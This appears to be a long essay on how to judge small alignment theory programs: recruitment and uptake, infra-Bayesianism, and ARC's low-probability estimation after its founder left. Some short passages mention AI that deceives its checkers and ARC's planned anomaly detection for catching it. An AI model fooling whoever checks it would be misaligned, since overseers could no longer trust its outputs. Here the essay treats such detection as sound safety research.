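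Another problem concerns a random walk, a sequence of steps up or down chosen by coin toss. Two people can summarize the same walk by recording its position at different moments, and their latents won't match one to one. A few of one person's latents may still determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best anyone can prove, and whether similar results hold for models of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. These questions are specific enough for a mathematician to start on, though the problems in this first part build on Eisenstat's own agreement theorem and don't depend on the link to natural latents.

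### Whether the theorems help with an actual AI

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) seems to be the first attempt to compute condensation scores for language models. Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm, so Kirchner took features from a network's internal activity and labeled each one with the set of word positions it correlated with. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For comparison, Kirchner also used random directions and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

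On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing everything separately and the best possible score. It also did best when each feature was active 15% of the time, which was the true rate. On the openings of children's stories, it again beat the other two methods, but by a smaller margin. But when GPT-2, an early language model, had to remember which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis won easily. With only four features allowed, the autoencoder used each one to detect a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and missed most of the others.

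In random passages from the web, no method found much shared structure. The experiment treated each word position as an observation, and phrases or clauses might have worked better, so Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. Choosing the variables is an old problem, and it affects this experiment too. The rankings suggest the score measures something sensible, but they don't test whether two good models find the same concepts.

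Wentworth hopes to find a suitable goal among an AI's internal concepts and then direct the AI's planning toward it. In an update to *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold but says his main focus has shifted to finding the next one. Natural latents help identify which information a high-level description needs. They are much less help in explaining how a mind represents that information or what laws connect the variables. For example, they might pick out the temperature and volume of a gas without supplying the gas law.

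Some readers thought even this overstated the progress. One argued that concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds work, so an AI built differently might have no natural counterpart for them. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. This reader guessed that about 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to understanding concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, then said the figure might be closer to 1,000. These are impressions, but the first objection points to an assumption that the theorems don't prove. The theorems guarantee a translation only if the AI and the human make the same predictions about the same observations, and the AI's latents explain how those observations are related.

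Condensation has a similar gap because its score ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook that is light to carry can score well even if it would take centuries to decipher. Demski lists this among the reasons to doubt that condensation is a good model of thinking. Kirchner suggests a first test of the agreement theorem that needs no new mathematics, which is to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and see whether their best concepts match. Kirchner had not run the test when the post appeared.

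## What it means when few people join a program

Gillen and Chiang added theorems to two founders' programs during a short residency, but most programs attract less outside help. A funder who can't follow the mathematics can still count how many people have joined a program. Researchers disagree about what it means when that number stays low for years.

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 to Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't stack. He accepted Soares's examples but pointed out that mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight had both grown substantially and had several groups working on them. Researchers in the first area try to work out how trained neural networks compute their answers, and those in the second look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Hilton expected promising directions to gain people over time,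 even if slowly. He thought that if someone has spent many years on a direction and has tried and failed to get anyone else to join, part of the reason may be that the direction isn't very productive.

He added that he had no strong view on any particular program and that other explanations were possible. He also thought researchers could fix some of the problem themselves. He formed his own view of the field, used it to narrow the options to agendas he found plausible, and then deferred much more to other people when choosing among those. He expected advances in AI to help too, by turning some theories into testable methods. In his view, the small size of the six theory programs counts at least a little against them.

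### Why easy problems may attract more people

In December 2024, Wentworth published a much gloomier explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He wrote that his hope of alignment acquiring a paradigm was basically dead. He thought most researchers were like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth explained this mainly as a selection effect, using a story about two imaginary newcomers.

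Alice and Bob have just finished computer science courses at middling universities, and each gets a few months to try alignment research. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. He produces small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and stays. Funders keep supporting him because they can see his results, while his effect on safety is very hard to measure. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

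Debate is a form of scalable oversight, so Bob works in one of the areas Hilton used as an example of healthy growth. Hilton and Wentworth explain the same growth differently, and the growth alone can't show which of them is right. Wentworth also notes that, under his model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His argument weakens the evidence for popular directions but doesn't by itself provide evidence for unpopular ones. Alice would also have left if her problem had been impossible, so a funder who sees only that she left can't tell whether it was.

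Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He describes a third newcomer, Carol, who realizes that tampered sensors could hide a failure completely and briefly wonders how to manage without trusting them. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she turns back to something easier, and later she comes up with a reason for it. He also suggests that the head of an AI company who hears two experts' views of the danger will adopt the one that is easier to reconcile with racing ahead.

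His remedy is to recruit different people. He blames effective altruism student clubs for sending the field fairly typical science undergraduates, who he thinks can't make progress on the hardest problems. He writes that those problems take roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", though not the credentials, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He was more hopeful about the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, and wanted physicists who took up alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

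If he is right about the ability required, we learn little about a hard problem from the many people who tried it and left, because most of them lacked the ability to make progress. But he supports the claim with his own experience of talking to researchers, and gives no count of who made progress and what they had studied.

### Objections to Wentworth's account

When reviewers returned to the post about a year later, one gave it a negative score. This reviewer pointed out that alignment research was growing every year, including many approaches in agent foundations, and thought Wentworth was wrong about facts that anyone could check, such as the technical background of MATS scholars. The reviewer also defended Bob, arguing that it is often correct to choose a problem because it is tractable, since work on a problem where nobody can make progress achieves nothing. The reviewer added that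 in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway, so alignment may not be unusual. The reviewer thought most of the post was someone who likes physics-style research complaining that others have different taste.

Another complaint in the reviews was that Wentworth guessed at the mental failings of people who disagree. He had anticipated this and apologized for it in the post. He had also said he would take the claim about streetlights mostly as given, because arguing against every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages. That is understandable, but it means the selection story can't persuade anyone who thinks debate is valuable, because they can accept every step and still conclude that Bob was right to stay.

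A more favorable reviewer found the accounts of recruitment and of Carol's flinch insightful but disagreed about what researchers should do instead. The reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the whole problem.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a former Refine participant, was uneasy about Wentworth's praise for ILIAD, which he had helped organize. He thought blanket dismissals of mainstream work were unfair and would make it harder to argue for theory. He also relayed Adam Shai's comment that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show a better one, partly to check that they haven't fooled themselves. Someone replied that the useful question is where one more researcher would add the most. Mainstream safety research could be valuable and still benefit much less from that person than theory would.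 This is Kitcher's point about return functions, and it holds even if Wentworth is wrong about why the mainstream grew.

### How much low uptake should change an estimate

Bayes's rule shows where Hilton and Wentworth differ. Suppose 20 out of 100 programs are productive, and that nobody joins half of the productive ones or 90% of the unproductive ones. Of the 82 programs that nobody joins, 10 are productive, so the chance that such a program is productive is about 0.12. This is lower than the initial estimate of 0.2, as Hilton suggests it should be.

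Now suppose productive programs are so hard to learn that 85% of them attract nobody. Then 17 productive and 72 unproductive programs have no uptake, so the chance that a program without uptake is productive is 0.19. In this case, low uptake is almost no evidence of whether a program is productive.

The second calculation somewhat favors founders because it assumes that difficulty keeps people out of productive programs only. Unproductive programs can be just as hard to learn. If difficulty reduces every program's chance of attracting anyone by 70%, 85% of productive programs and 97% of unproductive ones attract nobody. The table includes this case and another in which the productive programs are the hardest to join. All the percentages are invented.

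| Who finds it hard to recruit | Productive programs that nobody joins | Unproductive programs that nobody joins | Chance a program is productive if nobody joins | Chance it is productive if people join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly unproductive programs | 50% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Productive programs almost as often | 85% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Everyone, because entry costs are high | 85% | 97% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
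| Productive programs most of all | 95% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The last row is a strong version of Wentworth's view, in which people joining a program is a bad sign. This version holds only if valuable problems are usually harder to make progress on than worthless ones, which his selection story doesn't establish. If difficulty is unrelated to value, so is uptake, and the estimate stays at 0.2 however many people join.

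The third row seems the most realistic for mathematical theory. When joining is hard for everyone, an empty program is weak evidence of anything, but a program that people do join is as promising as it would be if joining were easy. A funder should therefore give more weight to the few people who joined than to the many who didn't.

Hilton was talking about many years of failure, though, and the evidence from those years can add up. If the percentages in the third row apply to each year independently, five years without a recruit lower the estimate to 0.11, slightly below the estimate after a single failure in the first row. But the years are rarely independent. If newcomers give up each year because the same definitions are badly explained, the fifth failure adds little evidence to the first. It adds more if the founder has rewritten the explanation in the meantime and people still don't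 join.

The calculation also depends on what "productive" means. A program may prove good theorems that never help anyone align an AI, or it may have an approach that would work but take too long. A researcher could reasonably decline to join in either case. Kosoy's program is a useful example because it has published theorems, a demanding entry standard and a long record of looking for recruits.

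### Infra-Bayesianism

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes starting the learning-theoretic agenda from machine learning theory and AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, and looking for the ingredients they lack. The best-known ingredient so far is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe completely.

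An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. It can go badly wrong if the truth isn't on the list. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to the theory, gives the example of an agent that assumes it is watching independent tosses of a biased coin. The results actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses the agent has seen five heads, and by the usual formula it gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight tosses are all tails. It then favors tails, and the next sixteen tosses are all heads. More data doesn't fix this because every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

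A real agent can't avoid this by making the list longer. The world contains the agent, other agents like it and a great deal else, so an exact description of the world would take more computation than the agent has. In an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, some things can be left open. The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and it doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It values each action by the expected payoff under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that action, and chooses the action with the highest value:

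value of an action = the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set

Suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise, and an agent knows only that the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. This agent values the bet at 0.3, so it prefers a sure payment of 0.4. A Bayesian who considered every chance in that range equally likely would value the bet at 0.45 and choose it over the payment.

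This caution makes more sense against an opponent than against a machine with no stake in the bet, where it looks excessive. In another example from the introduction, Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. The other player can decline or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks his choice of answer can't affect which question he gets, expects to gain 5 cents on average, so he bets. But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions and asks one he would get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. For any way she might bet, her set includes a distribution under which she loses money on average, so she declines and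 loses nothing.

The full theory uses more general objects than sets of distributions, partly because such sets are hard to update on new evidence without losing useful information. Many readers get stuck at this point.

### What the group has published

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy study an agent that has to learn, as it acts, which hypothesis of this kind is true. They measure its regret, which is how much less reward it earns over time than the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the furniture and the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people in the house are harder to predict and may change their behavior in response to what the robot did last week.

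The paper gives a general theory of when such learning is possible and applies it to two known problems. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a game with a limited number of states against an unpredictable environment. The previous bound, which came from researchers interested in learning among several agents, grew as the number of games to the power 2/3. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows as the square root of the number of games. Playing a million times as many games multiplies the old bound by 10,000 and the new one by 1,000. The other is a version of the slot machine problem described earlier, where they improved on Kosoy's own result. If the hypotheses have ten dimensions, one factor in the bound falls from 100 to 10.

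Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient enough to be practical, and they leave open whether a fast one could achieve the same rate. They presented the paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. Kosoy's earlier slot machine result appeared that year in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

A third paper, Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), drops probabilities and considers predictions with several acceptable answers. In the programming language Python, a file that begins "2=" has to continue with another equals sign. After "2==" the next symbol could be a 3 or an x, but not a #. The learner predicts a set of possible next symbols, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out the symbol that comes next or includes one that the true rule forbids. Seeing a 3 doesn't reveal whether a # was allowed, so the learner gets no direct feedback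 on the second kind of mistake.

Kosoy proved that the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes can behave in only three ways. Depending on the rules the learner has to choose among, the number stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of the number of predictions, or grows in proportion to the number of predictions. The square-root case doesn't occur in ordinary online learning, but it does in a known problem called apple tasting, where the learner gets feedback only after making one of two possible predictions. Kosoy showed how to translate that problem into the new one. The paper went online in June 2025 and appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

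These papers make it hard to argue that few people join because the program produces nothing. Learning theorists reviewed the work, and part of it improves on a bound that outsiders had set for their own reasons. But the reviewers weren't judging whether the theorems will help align an AI, which is what a funder in this field wants to know.

The papers may also be easier to build on than the theory they came from. Kosoy announced the first on an alignment forum as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but the official title uses the ordinary academic word "robust". A learning theorist could work on the open question about a fast algorithm without reading the original posts. That would count as uptake, but a funder who counted only the group's members would miss it.

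### Who can join, and what trainees have done

Kosoy's most recent call for trainees, dated 14 January 2026, was for a summer fellowship at PIBBSS. Applicants needed a strong background in mathematics and had to have proved original, nontrivial theorems. Academic writing experience was highly desirable. Kosoy described the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, though formal credentials weren't required. This profile is close to Wentworth's physics postdoc, and the requirements exclude most people who enter alignment through student clubs.

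Fellows would choose a project from Kosoy's list and work alone or in a group. In a typical project, they would take an existing idea from the agenda, explain it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had so far, and perhaps prove basic results that later work would need. Much of this is distillation, in the sense used earlier. Kosoy said that trainees at MATS had already completed projects of similar difficulty.

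David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written during a MATS scholarship, compares what the two theories can guarantee about an agent's performance in general environments. Infra-Bayesianism was developed mainly to provide such guarantees. The paper's theorems are not new and come from Kosoy's writing and the academic literature. But Matolcsi understood the theory well enough to compare it with its main competitor, so the training taught him something.

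Matolcsi also wrote a review of infra-Bayesianism that he called mostly critical. By the reasoning above, the opinion of someone who has learned the theory is much better evidence than the absence of people who haven't. But it is still one opinion, and Appel also learned the theory thoroughly and kept working on it. According to Matolcsi's review, Kosoy thought that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts, which would mean that hardly anyone was in a position to judge it.

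One reader offered $500 for a clearer explanation of the theory in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No submission was quite what the reader had asked for, but Matolcsi came closest with a nontechnical introduction and received 75% of the money. Someone who asked for more explanation of the 2025 conference paper was told to read the paper, since its first 13 pages explain all the results. That is reasonable advice for a mathematician, but other readers will probably need the introductory series.

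### Four years of looking for recruits

Kosoy has repeatedly tried to recruit people. Kosoy's posts include a job offer in March 2022 for someone to communicate infra-Bayesianism, another that April for a mathematician, and a prize that September with a fast track into research. A training track at MATS and a reading list followed in late 2023, video lectures in 2024, and a survey of interest in a mentorship program in February 2025.

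In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview from April 2023, Kosoy replied that Soares's argument about stacking didn't apply to this agenda, which had a variety of "shovel-ready" problems that people could attack in parallel. Kosoy also planned to put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers. The January 2026 call made the same claim about parallel work and said the agenda needed more researchers.

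Some evidence supports this. The group lists three main areas of work: how learning can exploit the way complex things are made of simpler parts, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. Trainees have also completed separate projects. But most of those projects explained existing ideas, which several people can do at once even if the hardest research has to proceed one step at a time. The founder is also the one who judges the problems ready. Nobody has yet tested the claim by giving the program, say, six full-time mathematicians.

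Kosoy asked on the funding website Manifund for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists Kosoy and Appel as the team. It is undated but was online by March 2026, when it was marked "Not funded", with $0 raised and no comments. CORAL doesn't appear to have announced a third researcher or a new grant for one since then, though a group this small might not announce either.

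By Kosoy's own stated goal, the attempt to scale up had mostly failed by then. But the four years of low recruitment don't count as four separate pieces of evidence against the mathematics. The first years of recruiting came before the reading list, the lectures and the 2025 introduction, so the work was harder for newcomers to get into then than it is now. If difficult explanations were the main obstacle, recruitment should have become easier since 2025. The 2026 fellowship was an early chance to test this, but Kosoy said that even exceptional fellows might get a paid position afterward only if funding allowed.

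Some people may also have stayed away because they thought the theory would come too late. Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably multiple decades away, and that theory was the best use of whatever extra time policy could provide. MIRI had once supported the same kind of research but turned to policy because its leaders thought there was too little time to finish it. Someone who agreed with MIRI's leaders would decline to join even if every theorem was useful. This is a reason to doubt the program's value, but it applies equally to any other theory that would take as long.

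Wentworth's selection story doesn't fit this case well. Alice left because she had no results to show, whereas Kosoy's group has theorems, conference papers and trainees with finished projects. Like Bob, its members can see that they are making progress. A high entry standard and a shortage of money are a simpler explanation for the small team.

The funding record is mixed too. The group spent about $400,000 in the year before the request. The money came from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. Several funders had therefore reviewed the program and chosen to support it, though nobody on Manifund paid to expand it. Kosoy listed three likely ways the expansion could fail, including not finding a suitable researcher and hiring one who turned out not to be skilled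 enough. Without a salary to offer, the group couldn't find out how likely either of these was.

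## What happens to a program when its founder leaves

A research program can continue after its founder leaves if other people have learned it well enough to carry on the work, but it stops if most of the knowledge is in the founder's head, however many papers it has produced. In a group as small as Kosoy's, the founder's departure would soon show how much the others had learned.

A program can continue in different ways after its founder leaves. Its members may keep working together but change the subject. Newcomers may take up its questions but ignore the founder's answers. Outsiders may use its results without joining. A program can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

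Too few founders in alignment theory have left for anyone to measure what usually happens. Economists have measured a related effect in the life sciences by comparing the fields and colleagues of scientists who died mid-career with those of similar scientists who lived.

### What co-authors lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Sudden deaths suit this kind of study because they are unrelated to how the research was going. A scientist who resigns may have run out of ideas, or may have a team that no longer needs help, and either would distort the comparison.

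Co-authors' output also changes for reasons unrelated to the death, since people slow down late in their careers and old collaborations fade. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched 5,064 of the 5,267 co-authors with someone who had worked with a similarly prominent scientist who was still alive. The people in each pair had similar career lengths, publication records and histories of working with their star. Suppose the co-authors of stars who died go from 10 papers a year to 8, while their matches go from 10 to 9. The death then accounts only for the difference between 9 and 8, a loss of about 11%.

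After losing the star, the co-authors produced about 8% less, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. Their output fell by just over 5% even when papers written with the star were left out, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole decline. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output didn't recover.

Co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost the most. The star's former students did no worse than other co-authors, and neither did those whose star had influence over government grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas, but couldn't rule out some kinds of patronage, such as the star speaking to a journal editor on their behalf. Many of the co-authors ran their own laboratories, so someone whose whole research career rests on a founder's definitions could easily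 lose more.

### What outsiders do next

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed topics instead of people in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied 452 stars who died while still active, this time including deaths after a long illness. For each paper a star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life, they collected the papers most similar to it in wording and subject keywords, and treated each collection as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 more in the same way around papers by living stars. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so a subfield couldn't shrink merely because its star had stopped writing.

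After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so for every 100 papers, their output fell from about 11 to 9, while everyone else's rose from about 89 to 97. The overall increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The new papers by outsiders were often important. The number in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on the subfield's central topics but used more recent research from outside it. Most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the star.

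Few of the stars held posts that would have let them keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review government grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so eminent, which fits their finding that most of the new entry followed the deaths of the most accomplished stars. The people left behind may deter newcomers too. Outsiders seemed to enter less often when a subfield's papers cited one another more than was typical or when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although the evidence for this is weaker.

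The two results are compatible. A leading scientist makes close colleagues more productive but discourages strangers from entering the subfield, and the scientist's death removes both effects. The subfields did well overall because they contained far more strangers than colleagues.

### Why a program of two people is different

In a founder-led program, the proportions are closer to the reverse. If the founder's collaborators had written 90 of every 100 papers and the percentage changes stayed the same, they would write about 19 fewer papers and everyone else about one more. These figures exclude the founder's own papers, which may be most of the program's output. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and note that the life sciences seldom have the very small teams found in pure mathematics.

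Outsiders would also find it harder to step in than in biology. A biologist who has avoided a famous rival's subfield often already has a lab and most of the necessary techniques. Someone who had stayed out of infra-Bayesianism would have to learn the theory first, after the person best able to explain it had left. Fear of contradicting the founder is probably a smaller obstacle in alignment theory than in biology, because forum readers criticize founders freely.

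A founder who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can still answer questions, write papers with the old team and come back. Christiano has written papers with his old team and come back, and he may also have answered questions.

### The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. He left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, where he was technical lead. Jacob Hilton ran ARC while Christiano was away. Hilton had argued in 2023 that low uptake counts somewhat against a program. His short MATS profile, *Jacob Hilton*, lists him as executive director, with a background in pure mathematics.

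In 2025 the group took up a more specific goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains with an example. Suppose a company wants to know how often a neural network will do something catastrophic. It can try random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if they happen once in 10¹⁸ inputs, it will almost certainly never see one. Suppose also that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate the three chances separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply them. ARC wants algorithms that exploit this kind of structure, even when it is far too complicated for a person to understand.

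The new standard is called the matching sampling principle. If someone runs N random inputs through a network and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, there is an algorithm that can do at least as well in roughly the same time, given a short explanation of the network's structure:

average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

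The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. An explanation could satisfy ARC's first version of the principle by simply containing the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen versions of the question.

A small circuit shows what an explanation might contribute. Three switches are each on half the time. A lamp lights if two conditions hold: the first and second switches are both on, and the second and third are both on. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so an algorithm that treats them as independent estimates that the lamp is lit 1/16 of the time. The right answer is 1/8 because both conditions depend on the second switch, a fact that a good explanation would include.

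### Whether the central question changed

The visitor describes ARC as having moved from eliciting latent knowledge to the matching sampling principle. ARC's ultimate aim is much the same, because it still hopes to use explanations of a network to catch dangerous behavior that tests miss. The principle adds a way to tell whether a method is good enough. ARC was already producing estimates based on such explanations, but it had no particular benchmark for judging them.

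It is harder to tell who chose the new goal. *Competing with sampling* presents it as the group's decision, and its author first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, which suggests that people other than the founder could set the problems. But Christiano also co-authored the main paper that followed, so he contributed at some stage and may have advised the group all along.

The author also describes 2025 as the fastest year of conceptual and theoretical progress since that internship. This is one member's judgment, and there is no way to know how ARC would have done had Christiano stayed, so it doesn't show that ARC did better without its founder.

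*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, is easier to check. It describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network without running the network. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes it. For a network with n units in each layer, it needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, provided n is large enough. In tests with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run, because nobody had made a serious effort to optimize it for the hardware.

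The general method dates from 2022, when Christiano was still at ARC. But ARC says it found the details that made the method accurate only because it had since adopted the goal of beating sampling. So the group did more than finish its founder's old work.

These networks, however, are untrained and have random weights. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team moved from experiments on language models to these simpler networks. This change made the questions easier to answer precisely but took the work further from the systems people worry about.

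### What other people could use

ARC's staff has changed more than its research questions. ARC now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Eric Neyman, whose conjecture Dunbar and Aaronson tested, isn't among them. David Matolcsi, who wrote the critical review of infra-Bayesianism, also worked at ARC and left. He has since published a series of posts, which ARC announced on its own site, explaining ARC's whole plan and where it might fail. He clearly learned the plan, even if he no longer works on it.

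ARC has also tried to give outsiders something to work on. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for other researchers to try to explain. In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

One contestant's account suggests that the paper's main result transfers well. The contestant told a language model to rewrite one of ARC's published algorithms in Python and then keep improving it. Language models did almost all the work on the entry, including the research and experiments, and the write-up lists 69 ideas that didn't work. By comparison, Soares couldn't finish his review of Wentworth's theory even after questioning him at length. But the contestant may not have had to learn much of ARC's theory, so the entry is better evidence that the algorithm is usable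 than that the program has gained a researcher.

In his account of the research, published on ARC's website, Winer describes which other parts outsiders could take over. He thinks the search for better estimators is extremely easy to divide up. One academic could extend the work to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Another could study abstract computers and a third a problem from physics, each bringing knowledge of a different kind of system. If Winer is right, this part of the program could stack in Soares's sense, at least for a while.

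Winer is much less hopeful about handing over the rest of the work. The estimators also have to work on real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and for now that problem takes too much background to give to outsiders. Deciding what an AI should be aligned to requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the wider field, and few people have both. ARC also has no nontrivial example in which it fully understands how to find a network's structure and describe it in a form an estimator can use. Winer writes that continued failure to produce one would be a "huge red flag".

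One idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, has barely passed even to the people inside ARC. It would detect when a network gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reason, perhaps because it has learned to fool whoever is checking. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues still think it is possible. Work on it is mostly on hold. The term "mechanistic" isn't fully defined either, and the group relies on its members' shared sense of what counts. More than one person now has that sense, but a newcomer would still have to learn it from them.

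Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano expects ARC to grow quickly. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now making a specific bet that could prove wrong. That is an unusually direct answer to Feyerabend's question about why a program shouldn't always wait a little longer. That answer depends on the sharper goal the group adopted while he was away.

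### When MIRI ended its team

MIRI's case differs because an institution gave up the research, rather than a founder leaving a group that wanted to continue. MIRI turned toward policy and ended its agent foundations team in 2024. One line of the team's research continued elsewhere, and people outside the team used the results. Eisenstat published condensation in 2025, and Gillen, who had also worked at MIRI, helped connect it to Wentworth's theory.

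This doesn't show how much of the team's work survived. Eisenstat could keep working on condensation outside MIRI because he was its author, so his success is evidence that a founder can continue a program without the original employer, which is almost the opposite of a program continuing without its founder. Gillen and Chiang's theorems are better evidence that other people had learned the ideas. Successes are also easier to find than losses, because when everyone drops a problem, there is usually no paper about it.

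Two cases couldn't establish how often programs survive, even if both counted as complete successes. If only half of all programs survived losing their founder, two out of two would still survive a quarter of the time. ARC also had an advantage, since it had salaries to offer, several researchers and someone ready to take over. It was already the least founder-led of the six programs, so its survival is weak evidence about what would happen to Kosoy's or Wentworth's program.

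## What would show that a program is ready for more people

A funder needs to know whether anyone else could carry on Kosoy's or Wentworth's program before its founder leaves. There are early signs to look for, but people disagree about which ones matter, partly because they disagree about how a field acquires a paradigm.

In his 2021 advice to newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage about writers on optics before Newton and says it describes alignment very well. He concludes that researchers will have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames (the concepts they use to think about the problem), tools and strategy. He thinks ideas can't spread and eventually form a paradigm without such explanation. Researchers also need to explain their work to get useful comments and to get paid, since a newcomer rarely has results to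 show a grantmaker.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this gets Kuhn wrong. Kuhn wrote that paradigms win because they are better than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners see as acute. On Kwa's reading, a field arrives at a paradigm when somebody solves a problem that people with other approaches already thought important, which shows that part of the solver's frame is correct. Researchers don't get there by talking until they agree on some average of everybody's frames. Kwa would have researchers talk to their rivals mainly to learn which problems the rivals think are important, and then try to solve those problems using their own frames. The rivals Kwa has in mind range from Soares and Christiano to David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks.

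Kwa's view is closer to Kuhn's history, in which Franklin won people over by explaining the Leyden jar. But Kwa and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to, because Wentworth said only that explaining frames is necessary, and Kwa added in an edit that researchers first have to develop their frames by solving some problems with them. Alignment theory also has no equivalent of the Leyden jar, so a rival has to learn a founder's definitions before judging whether a theorem solves anything. Explanations help rivals make that judgment, but they aren't evidence that the theorem solves a problem.

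Wentworth's advice also doesn't help programs recruit. He tells newcomers to work out for themselves what the key problems are and not to commit to senior researchers' strategies, so anyone who follows his advice becomes another founder instead of joining an existing program.

### Work that can't pass a test yet

Most programs would fail Kwa's test in their early years, and some people think that is appropriate. Wentworth compares his own research plan to building a very tall tower. Until late in the project, the builders learn more from testing metals and loading beams than from putting up towers. He also thinks alignment researchers don't yet know which questions are most important. If so, a rival's favorite problem may be badly chosen too, and solving it would prove little.

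A commenter who wanted a second attempt at Refine suggested judging people at this stage by whether they produce ideas, discard the bad ones, and face the hard parts of the problem. That seems a sensible way to decide whom to pay for a year, but it doesn't justify giving that person five assistants. Open-ended work can be worth its founder's salary long before a second salary would be useful, so a program that fails all the tests below may still be worth funding at its present size.

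### What to look for

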